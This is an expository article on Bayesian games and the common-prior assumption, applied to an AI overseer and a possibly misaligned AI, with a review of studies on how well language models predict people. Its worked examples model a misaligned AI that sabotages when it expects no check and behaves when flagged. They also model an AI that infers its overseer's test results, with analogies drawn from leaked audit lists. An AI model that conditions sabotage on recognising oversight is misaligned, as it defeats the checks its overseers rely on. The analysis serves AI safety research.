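# The common-prior assumption in human-AI games and reversed information asymmetry

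## Types, priors and equilibrium when players lack information

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the other players do. A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

Players often do not know each other's payoffs. Game theorists usually handle this with the common-prior assumption, under which all players start with the same probabilities for whatever they do not know, and their beliefs differ later only because they have received different information. AI safety researchers use games of this kind to model an AI system and its overseer, the person or organisation that tests, corrects or shuts down the system. An AI trained on human text may know a good deal about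 its overseer's beliefs, tests and incentives while the overseer knows little about the AI's goals, so it is an open question how well a common prior describes the pair.

The common-prior assumption addresses a problem older than AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, wrote in 1944 that they could not avoid assuming completely informed players, as Morris (2018) recalls in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) attributed the theory's limited progress beyond that point to an infinite regress.

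An overseer deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs a view about what the system's goals are, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation. The system's behaviour depends on what it thinks her goals are, so she also needs a view about that, which is a second-order expectation. She also needs a view about what the system thinks she thinks about its goals, and there is no level at which she can safely stop. If she expresses her expectations as probabilities, her first-order expectation is a probability distribution over possible goals, her second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a game of five, each player needs four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones.

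### Harsanyi's lottery

Harsanyi solved this by replacing the game, in several steps, with an equivalent one that does not require working through the regress.

Harsanyi began by showing that a modeller can represent any ignorance about a game's rules as ignorance about payoffs. Suppose the overseer does not know whether an AI system can copy itself to another server. The modeller can treat copying as an option for every system, but give it such a low payoff for systems that cannot copy themselves that they would never choose it.

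He then gathered into one list everything relevant to the game that a player knows about its own situation and the others do not, such as its goals, costs, payoffs and beliefs. He called this list the player's attribute vector. Each value that the list could take is a possible *type* of that player.

Last, he added an opening move by chance, which game theorists call Nature. Nature draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution. All the players know this distribution, but each sees only its own type before acting. The draws need not be independent, so a player can learn something about the others from its own type.

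Morris compares a type to a hand in poker. Everyone knows the deck and the rules, but nobody sees the other players' hands. In Harsanyi's terms, a game of incomplete information, in which the players do not know the rules, has become a game of complete but imperfect information, in which they know the rules but Nature's move is partly hidden from them.

The lottery does not have to be a real event. Harsanyi called it unrealistic to suppose that a player exists for a time before it has a type. He described the distribution as the view of an outside observer who has exactly the information that all the players share.

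A small example shows how the construction works. Suppose that Nature makes an AI system aligned, meaning that it has the goals its overseer wants, with probability 0.8, and misaligned with probability 0.2. The overseer runs a test and keeps the result to herself. The test flags 5% of aligned systems and 50% of misaligned ones. The AI's type is its goals and the overseer's type is her test result, so Nature's distribution has four entries:

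| | Flag | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Misaligned AI | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A player's *prior* is its probabilities before it receives private information, and its *posterior* is its probabilities afterwards. The overseer's prior that the system is misaligned is 0.2. If she sees a flag, Bayes' rule gives her posterior:

P(misaligned | flag) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

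After a clean result it is 0.10 / 0.86, or about 0.12.

The same four numbers are also enough to answer the questions that made up the regress. A misaligned AI knows that the test flags half of the systems like it. It therefore gives probability 0.5 to facing an overseer who is 71% sure that it is misaligned, and 0.5 to facing one who puts the chance at 12%. This belief about another player's beliefs is called a higher-order belief. An aligned AI gives the suspicious overseer a probability of only 0.05. At the next level, an overseer who has seen a flag is 71% sure that she faces an AI that gave a flag probability 0.5. Manea's *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the general procedure, which is to add up, at each level, the probabilities of all the other players' types that hold a given belief.

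Harsanyi started with types and derived beliefs from them. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir later built a formal model of the infinite hierarchies of beliefs in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985). They also proved that a finite model can approximate any self-contained system of such beliefs as closely as desired, which gives some support to the usual practice of working with a few types.

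### Bayesian equilibrium

A strategy in a game with types is a plan that names an action for each type the player might turn out to be. A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each type of each player does best given its beliefs and the others' strategies. In symbols, write s(t) for the action that a player's strategy gives to type t, and u for the player's payoff. Then for every type t of every player, and every other action a open to that player:

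E[u(s(t), others' strategies) | t] ≥ E[u(a, others' strategies) | t]

A player of type t calculates the expected payoff by averaging over everything that type does not know, using that type's own beliefs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

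Suppose the overseer in the example either deploys the AI or halts it. Without seeing her choice, the AI either works as asked or attempts sabotage. The overseer receives 1 if she deploys an AI that works as asked, −4 if she deploys one that attempts sabotage, and 0 if she halts it. An aligned AI always prefers to work as asked. A misaligned AI receives 0 if it works as asked. If it attempts sabotage, it receives 2 when she deploys it and −1 when she halts it.

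The following strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium. The aligned AI works as asked, the misaligned AI attempts sabotage, and the overseer halts after a flag and deploys after a clean result. To check this, take each type in turn:

- If the overseer thinks the system misaligned with probability p, deploying is worth (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, to her. That is positive only when p is below 0.2. At 0.71 she should halt and at 0.12 she should deploy.
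- The misaligned AI expects a flag half the time, so sabotage is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to it. Working as asked is worth 0.
- The aligned AI has no reason to change.

The misaligned AI's choice depends on its belief about the overseer's type. If it thought the probability of a flag was above two-thirds, sabotage would have a negative expected payoff, and it would work as asked. Predicting its behavior therefore requires knowing its probabilities as well as the overseer's.

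### Common knowledge

The analysis of Harsanyi's game requires the table of probabilities to be *common knowledge*, meaning that every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. A few levels of this knowledge may not be enough in practice. The standard demonstration is Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, which Manea sets out.

Two players each decide whether to join a venture. The state is good or bad with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. In the good state, each player gains 0.4 if both join, but a player who joins alone loses 0.6. In the bad state, joining always loses money. Staying out pays 0 in either state. If the state is good, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, and the two computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one goes missing. Each message goes missing with probability one half. Each player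 sees how many messages their own computer has sent or received.

Neither player joins, however many messages get through. If player 2 has received nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that the state is bad and player 1 is staying out. Joining is better than staying out only if the chance of the other player staying out is below 0.4, so player 2 stays out. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, either her message or the reply was lost, and her message is twice as likely to be the one lost. She therefore assigns probability two thirds to player 2 having received nothing and staying out, so she stays out too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. If the good state were common knowledge, both players joining would be an equilibrium.

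### The common-prior assumption

The formal statement below follows Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*. Let each state be a full description of everything that is uncertain, and let P be the set of states that a player cannot rule out, given its information. The players' beliefs satisfy the common-prior assumption if there is a single probability distribution μ over the states such that, for every player, every P that the player might learn, and every event E:

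the player's belief in E, given P = μ(E and P) / μ(P)

Lipman also requires μ(P) to be above zero for every such P, so that the division is always defined. The overseer used this rule after a flag when she divided μ(E and P), which was 0.10, by μ(P), which was 0.14. The AI's beliefs about her test result come from the same μ with a different P.

Lipman gives an example of beliefs that violate the common-prior assumption. Two people have no private information, yet one gives a certain state probability 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3. Since neither has learned anything, a common prior μ would have to assign that state both probabilities. Suppose an asset is worth 1 in that state and 2 otherwise, and the first person owns it. The owner values it at 4/3 and the other person at 5/3. Both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2, and this is common knowledge. By the no-trade theorem, this cannot happen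 among risk-neutral players with a common prior.

The common-prior assumption requires the players' priors to match each other, but not the true frequencies. If half of all systems like the one in the example were misaligned, and both players started with a 20% probability of misalignment, their prior would be common but not *correct*. Lipman's definition does not even require the players to give the true state a probability above zero. Harsanyi lists the players' knowledge of the prior as a separate condition on the game.

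A common prior, or its absence, is harder to observe than the formula suggests. Lipman studied finite models in which the players' priors differ but agree on which states are possible. He proved that for any such model and any number N, there is a model with a common prior in which the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs are the same up to level N. In the common-prior version of the asset example, the two people still value the asset at 4/3 and 5/3, and they know this about each other to N levels, but it is no longer common knowledge. So even measuring ten levels of an overseer's and an AI's beliefs about each other would not usually show whether the two shared a prior.

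Bayesian equilibrium does not require a common prior. Each type uses its own beliefs, and Manea's slides define a Bayesian game first and add the common prior as an extra condition. Harsanyi noted this in 1967 and credited the economist Reinhard Selten with the solution of treating each type as a separate player with its own beliefs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he extended the theory to what he called inconsistent games, in which the players' beliefs cannot all be derived from a single distribution. He still advised modellers to use a common distribution unless they had special reasons not to.

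Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, report from a conversation with Selten that Harsanyi's framework was controversial at first because it assumed that players know the true distribution of types. Later work largely followed Harsanyi's advice, and by 2003 Lipman could write that "virtually all of game theory" used the common-prior assumption. Morris complains that although Harsanyi's types can represent any beliefs about beliefs, economists mostly went back to models with a few simple types, which reintroduce strong common-knowledge assumptions without stating them. The table above is such a model, since it assumes both players know there are only two kinds of AI and two possible test results.

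## Who knows what in a game between an overseer and an AI

In the example above, a misaligned AI knew that the test flags half of the systems like it, but not whether the overseer had seen a flag this time. Suppose the AI could now tell whether she had, perhaps from the wording of her instructions, and she did not suspect this. She would know no more about its goals than before, and would still halt after a flag and deploy after a clean result. The AI would attempt sabotage after a clean result and work as asked after a flag, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

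In *reversed information asymmetry*, the AI knows the overseer's type better than the overseer knows the AI's. In the full form, the AI gives probability 1 to the overseer's actual costs, beliefs and test results, while the overseer, after everything she has observed, still thinks the AI could have any of two or more sets of goals that would lead it to behave differently. Partial knowledge is harder to compare. For example, an AI might know almost everything about an overseer except the one belief that determines whether she shuts it down, and we have no common scale for comparing that gap with her uncertainty about its goals. The full form is therefore a benchmark that real cases will usually fall short of.

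Harsanyi's framework can already represent this. According to course notes from the University of Helsinki, a type can contain information about other players as well as a player's own preferences. In the example, the misaligned AI becomes two types, one that knows of a flag and one that knows of a clean result.

### What may be private

Six things matter in a game between an overseer and an AI: the human's preferences, the AI's goals, facts about the world (such as whether a piece of code works), the overseer's beliefs and costs, her rule for checking (how often she checks), and each draw of that rule (whether she checks this time). Models differ in who is assumed to know each one.

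Economists study delegation with principal-agent models, in which a principal relies on an agent who has better or different information. *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 legal analysis, gives the example of a job candidate who knows more about their own competence than the employer does, and applies the idea to people who deploy an AI agent without knowing its abilities. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) extends two standard principal-agent problems to AI. Adverse selection arises when the principal lacks information about the agent's characteristics before delegating. In the AI version, people cannot easily interpret a model's internal workings. Moral hazard arises when the agent can take actions, or use information, that the principal cannot observe.

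In mathematical principal-agent models, such as the one in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the agent's type is private, the prior over types is common, and the principal can commit to rules in advance. The principal usually has no private type, but Maskin and Tirole (1990) studied one who does in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*. They found that, when her type does not directly affect the agent's payoff, she generally does strictly better than if the agent knew her type. An overseer whose type the AI can read would lose that advantage.

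In models of AI assistance, the AI is the less informed player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. Nature draws the human's preferences from a distribution that both players know, and the result, which only the human sees, is the only private information. The off-switch game, in which a human may shut an AI down, grew out of this work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the shared prior and notes that either player can therefore calculate the robot's beliefs, given the human's strategy. So the human in these models knows the AI's beliefs exactly.

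She also wants the AI to learn her preferences. In one game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. Suppose also that the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she made two staples and the robot assumed she was choosing as she would alone, it would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.02 on her own two items to inform it.

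Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that AI misalignment comes entirely from information asymmetry, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. That argument fails if training can produce an AI that knows what people want but pursues something else. An overseer facing an AI with other goals may prefer to reveal nothing.

The table compares the three cases.

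| | Ordinary principal-agent model | AI assistance model | Reversed asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's preferences | Both know | Only the human knows; both know the prior | Both know, at least in large part |
| AI's goals | Only the AI knows; both know the prior | Both know, since the AI pursues the human's reward | Only the AI knows; the overseer may lack even a correct prior |
| Facts about the world | The AI often knows more | Both know | Either may know more |
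| Overseer's beliefs and costs | Both know | Both know, apart from costs that are part of her preferences | Both know |
| Rule for checking | Both know; the overseer commits to it | The basic model has no checking | Both know; the AI may infer a rule she has not published |
| Each draw of the rule | Neither knows until the AI has acted | The basic model has no checking | The overseer knows; the AI knows only if it recognises the check |

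The asymmetry is reversed, in the sense used here, only if the AI knows more about its overseer than she knows about it. The row on facts about the world is not part of this definition. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes human-AI communication as a game in which both sides lack information and the AI has the advantage overall. An AI that knows more chemistry than its overseer has that general kind of advantage, but this alone does not reverse the asymmetry.

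The first and last columns are more similar than they look. If the overseer knows that the AI knows her type, and they share a prior about the AI's goals, she is in much the same position as an ordinary principal. Her position differs when she does not know what the AI knows about her, cannot commit to a rule, or starts from a different prior than the AI.

### People in general and this overseer

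An AI may know that most managers dislike delaying a product launch without knowing whether this manager would delay this launch after a worrying test result. In a game with types, general knowledge of people gives the AI a correct prior over overseers, but it needs knowledge of this overseer to learn her type. In the example, the misaligned AI already knew how often the test flags systems like it, and learning the result in its own case was worth 0.5 to it.

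Insurance is a real case in which data and AI have changed who knows what. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a customer who knows whether his habits are healthy but not whether he has a hidden physical vulnerability. The insurer knows neither, but unlike the customer, it knows from data on other people how strongly unhealthy habits and the vulnerability go together. Each therefore has an information advantage over the other.

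Someone who knows how people generally behave can learn about a particular person by observing what that person does. For example, an insurer can offer contracts designed so that people with different habits choose different ones, then estimate a customer's risk from his choice. Similarly, an AI that knows how people write when they are suspicious could learn something about an overseer's test result from a single message the overseer writes.

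### The rule and the draw

The IRS's statistics page *Compliance presence* gives audit rates for tax year 2021 of 6.6% for people with incomes of $10 million or more and 0.9% for those with incomes between $1 million and $5 million. A taxpayer can learn from these rates roughly what the audit rule has been, but not who is due for audit, which they could learn from a leaked list.

In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance* (2006), Alm and McKee tested in a laboratory how knowing about an audit in advance affects tax reporting. Their 144 participants earned money by sorting digits and decided how much of it to report for tax. All of them knew the audit rate, which ranged from 5% to 40%. Some learned whether they would be audited before filing, and others only afterward. Among those who learned before filing, nearly everyone who expected an audit reported everything, but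 those who knew they would not be audited reported less, and total compliance was lower than in the group that learned afterward. When audits found all hidden income, the average share of income reported was 48.0% among participants who learned before filing and 51.5% among those who learned afterward. When audits found only 65% of hidden income, the shares were 49.6% and 54.6%.

If everyone who expected an audit reported all their income, these averages imply that people who knew they would not be audited still reported about a third of theirs, which is more than simple theory predicts. A misaligned AI might not show the same restraint.

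*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a case outside the laboratory. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits by the accounting firm KPMG that it inspected in 2013. In 2015 KPMG hired a member of the board's staff, who brought confidential documents with him. They included the criteria for choosing audits to inspect (part of the rule) and the list of audits the board planned to inspect that year (the draw). KPMG passed information about the criteria to a consultant who was trying to predict future inspections.

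KPMG could make little use of the 2015 list of audits to be inspected, because it had already locked the working papers for all but two of them. In 2016 its staff got the new list in time to revise papers before the inspections, and the results improved substantially. Advance knowledge of a check helps most when there is still time to change what the inspector will see. An AI system is in that position if it recognises a test while it is still deciding how to act.

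### Whether the other side knows what you know

The 2016 list was valuable to KPMG partly because the board did not know the firm had it. An inspector who knew of the leak could have chosen different audits to inspect.

The flag example shows how strategies change when the overseer finds out. Suppose that she learns that the AI can tell what her test showed. Halting after every flag is no longer her best choice, since flagged systems now work as asked. But if she deployed every flagged system, the misaligned ones would go back to sabotage. In equilibrium both players randomise after a flag:

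- The overseer deploys one flagged system in three. Sabotage is then worth (1/3) × 2 − (2/3) × 1 = 0 to a misaligned AI, the same as working as asked.
- A flagged misaligned AI attempts sabotage 28% of the time. Since 71% of flagged systems are misaligned, she expects sabotage from 20% of them, and at that rate deploying is worth 0 to her, the same as halting.

The expected payoffs are still 1 for a misaligned AI and 0.36 for the overseer, as they were before she found out. But some flagged systems now run, and some of those attempt sabotage.

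In other games, a player is worse off when others know what it knows. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. If two drivers approach a one-lane bridge and both know that only one of them can see the other, the driver who can see has to brake. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, had already objected that such comparisons are between equilibria of two different games. He proved that if both are part of one larger game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when only its own information improves. By that analysis, knowing about its overseer can hurt an AI only when she takes that knowledge into account.

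A player who acts on private knowledge can also reveal it. In the insurance model, customers can infer something about the insurer's statistics from finely tuned contracts. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that the insurer does best by offering the same contract across one range of possible correlations, which hides the true value from customers, and revealing the correlation outside that range. Its profits are substantially higher if customers draw no inferences from the contracts. An AI that behaves well only when its overseer is suspicious gives her a similar clue, if she can see how it behaves both when she is suspicious and when she is not.

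### What equilibrium already assumes

In equilibrium, each player responds correctly to the other's strategy. Under standard theory, even an AI that has read nothing can therefore foresee what the overseer will do, so it may be unclear why an AI's knowledge of people should matter.

But a strategy specifies what the overseer does for every type, so the AI can know her strategy without knowing which test result she has seen. The AI can use what it has read about people to help infer the result. In the opening example, her strategy stayed the same, so the AI's whole gain came from this inference.

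Reading about people also bears on whether the equilibrium assumption is realistic. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players' choices form an equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows the other's strategy. If a strategy is randomised, the other player needs to know the probabilities but not the outcome. Neither has to know that the other knows these things. The paper also proves that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know what each expects the other to do, then those expectations form an equilibrium, even without a common prior.

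These conditions apply to both players, but human text mainly helps the AI meet them. It contains a lot about how people respond to suspicious results, and sometimes includes an organisation's own procedures. The overseer has much less information about what a misaligned AI does when it expects no check. She also cannot easily work out its strategy from its payoffs, because she does not know its goals.

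The overseer might instead learn from experience, but experience may not correct a mistaken belief. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) uses the idea of a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player does best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit what the player observes but may be wrong about the rest. The opening example is such an equilibrium if the overseer sees what a system does only when she deploys it. She believes that misaligned systems always attempt sabotage. She deploys after clean results and sees sabotage in about 12% of cases, as she expected. She halts after flags, so she never discovers that the flagged systems would have worked as asked. The AI correctly predicts her strategy, but she keeps her false belief about its strategy because that belief fits everything she sees.

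A modeller could drop the common prior but still assume that both players foresee each other's strategies, so that they disagree only about how likely each type is. Dekel and colleagues argue that learning rarely produces this combination, because players who observe enough to learn each other's strategies usually also learn how common each type is. An overseer who sees an AI's actions but never its goals could stay wrong about how common misalignment is, but she could also stay wrong about what misaligned systems do. A modeller who allows the first error therefore needs a reason to rule out the second.

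## What AI systems know about people and whether they use it

In the full form of reversed information asymmetry, the AI knows its overseer's type with certainty. Experiments with large language models suggest that real systems know less. The models forecast the average behaviour of groups well, but they are much worse at telling how one person differs from another. They can also misjudge what a person will do even when told what that person believes.

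### People in general

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. In such experiments, researchers show different material to different groups and ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. GPT-4 simulated the answers of people in each group, and Ashokkumar and colleagues calculated the treatment effects from those simulated answers.

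Across 469 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 was not just recalling results. But it systematically overestimated effect sizes.

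Newer models predict the size of effects more accurately. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments and asked them to forecast the effect of each treatment. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people). Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting no effect and 0.035 for always forecasting the average effect in the other papers.

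Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside it. This matters because a correct prior must get the spread right as well as the average.

These results support assuming that an AI has a roughly correct prior about how people behave in a situation described to it in detail. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast studies more accurately when the descriptions were longer. However, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that models that can predict the outcomes of economic field experiments still have blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved. The results also may not carry over to a manager deciding whether to shut down a product, who has more at stake than people answering a survey.

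More data on the right people can narrow such gaps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies excluded from that training, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before. An AI with access to an organisation's records of past safety reviews might similarly become better at predicting that organisation's overseers, though the experiment did not test this.

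### How rational models expect people to be

A model can forecast averages well and still be wrong about people in a consistent direction. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They had records of people's choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's choices.

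Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which someone sees a choice and infers what the chooser wanted. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Like the model, people overestimate how rational others are, so the model agreed with human opinion about human behaviour but was wrong about the behaviour itself. Human text contains many such opinions. These models date from 2024, and Vivalt's results suggest that their successors forecast better, at least for groups.

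The opening example shows how this error could matter. A misaligned AI that sees a flag and expects a perfectly rational overseer will work as asked. If the real overseer is under pressure to launch and deploys more than a third of flagged systems, the AI would have done better by sabotaging. If she is so nervous that she halts more than two thirds of the systems with clean results, the error can also lead the AI to sabotage when it would do better by working as asked.

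Models standing in for people are sometimes less rational than the people they simulate. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models simulated the participants in experiments on business decisions, and on average they came closer to the best decision than people had. One experiment measured how strongly forecasters react to the latest change in a series of numbers. In a stable environment, the right reaction was 0, meaning that forecasters should ignore the change. People's reaction was 0.59, and those of four models were between 0.15 and 0.40. In an unstable environment, the right reaction was 0.94. People's reaction was 0.89, and the models' were between 0.26 and 0.71. Because the models reacted less than people in both environments, they were more rational than people in the stable one but less rational in the unstable one.

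#### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Researchers can use games to measure how a model expects other players to reason. In "guess two-thirds of the average", every player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. A player who expects the others to reason that way names 22, and one more step gives 15. If all the players are rational and this is common knowledge, they all name 0, but most people stop after one or two steps.

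Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, put this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One version of the prompt described the other players as humans, another as AI models, and another as AI models "like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, which makes 4,200 trials. In 21 of the 28 models, the typical guess was clearly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against similar AIs than against AIs in general. The guesses of those 21 were:

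| Other players | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models "like you" | 0 | 3.7 |

The other seven models were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, typically guessed 50 whoever it was playing.

A guess of 20 makes sense for a player who expects an average of 30, so these models guessed as if people reason about one step ahead. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments with groups of 18, in which students guessed 29 on average and professionals at economics or psychology conferences guessed 19. Two-thirds of the average was about 19 for the students and 13 for the professionals, so a guess of 20 would have been almost perfect against the students but too high against the professionals. If overseers of AI systems reason more like the professionals, these models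 would underestimate them.

Against AIs, 12 of the 21 models had a median guess of 0 in both versions of the game. Guessing 0 makes sense only for a player who expects the others to guess close to 0, and so expects them to expect the same of everyone else. These models behaved as if AIs, unlike humans, had something near common knowledge of each other's rationality.

Kim interprets the results as evidence that the models are self-aware and consider themselves more rational than humans. The large difference between guesses against humans and guesses against AIs supports a narrower claim, that most of the models expect AIs to reason further than people do. Adding the words "like you" had only a small further effect. Kim notes that these words, the answer format and an instruction to think step by step may all have influenced the guesses, and that results from a single game may not apply to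 others.

Alekseenko and colleagues ran the same type of game with five models, in 16 scenarios that copied earlier experiments with people. They concluded that models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. This need not conflict with Kim's figures. The winning number is always below the average, so a model that guesses lower than most people may understand the game better. It has overestimated people only if its guess is below the winning number. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often guessed too low in this way and lost because they played too cleverly.

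The five models also made a mistake that had nothing to do with people. None of them identified that a player who names 0 can never lose when there are only two players. If the other player names x, the average is x/2 and the target is x/3, which is closer to 0 than to x. Models don't always expect too much reasoning from others or do too much themselves. Alekseenko and colleagues mention a money-request game in which other researchers found models less sophisticated than human players.

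Researchers have published many results from the guessing game over three decades, so a model may have learned from this literature that people guess around 30. There is no such literature on an overseer's decision about a new system.

### One particular person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of whether a model can predict individuals. A digital twin is a model that is given information about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. The researchers built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking, economic preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes.

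The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

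| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The hundreds of additional answers helped the model rank people, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Peng and colleagues describe the result in Bayesian terms. The model without personal information has a prior about how anyone would answer, the twin's answers reflect a posterior, and the posterior stays too close to the prior. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model without personal information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

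Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they reached was 0.232. More recently, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text they had written. Average errors were often low, but in many cases this was because the predictions stayed close to the population average. Predictions reflected the individual only for some models and some traits, most convincingly with GPT-4.

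Other researchers have reported better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from interviews and scored against each person's own consistency, because people change some of their answers when they retake a survey two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins scored 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographic facts. The twins scored 0.66 on economic games.

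The results disagree partly because they use different measures. A twin can score well on a survey by knowing which answers are common, but that knowledge doesn't raise the correlation that Peng and colleagues use. The correlation is more relevant to a game with an overseer, because the AI needs to know whether this overseer is more suspicious than most. The lower score on economic games also counts against the premise, since deciding whether to deploy a system is more like making a move in a game than answering a question about attitudes.

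This evidence does not show that an overseer's type is always hard to learn. The twins had to predict answers to new questions from answers to unrelated ones, but an AI working for an overseer may have her emails, instructions and comments on its earlier output, and some of these may state the relevant belief outright. Whether the AI can also recognise a particular test is a separate question, discussed under "Tests that the AI may recognise".

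### Using what the documents reveal

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants that recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. They invented 32 users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and had them all make the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The model could look up a profile of the user in some runs and read the user's emails in others. The project included 325,000 experiments.

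Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, although nobody had asked them to consider wealth. With access to the full profile, which stated the user's wealth, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest differences, $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. When the models had only the inbox, the difference in flight prices still averaged about a third of what it was with the profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a larger difference when it could open only two emails ($175) than when it could open them all ($91), apparently because it nearly always opened the two financial emails first.

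A wealthy traveller may want a more expensive flight, so a price difference alone does not show that the model worked against the user. The evidence is clearer when users asked for the cheapest option. With that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the difference shrank to about $20. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than cost. When users gave a maximum price in dollars, the difference nearly disappeared for most of the capable models.

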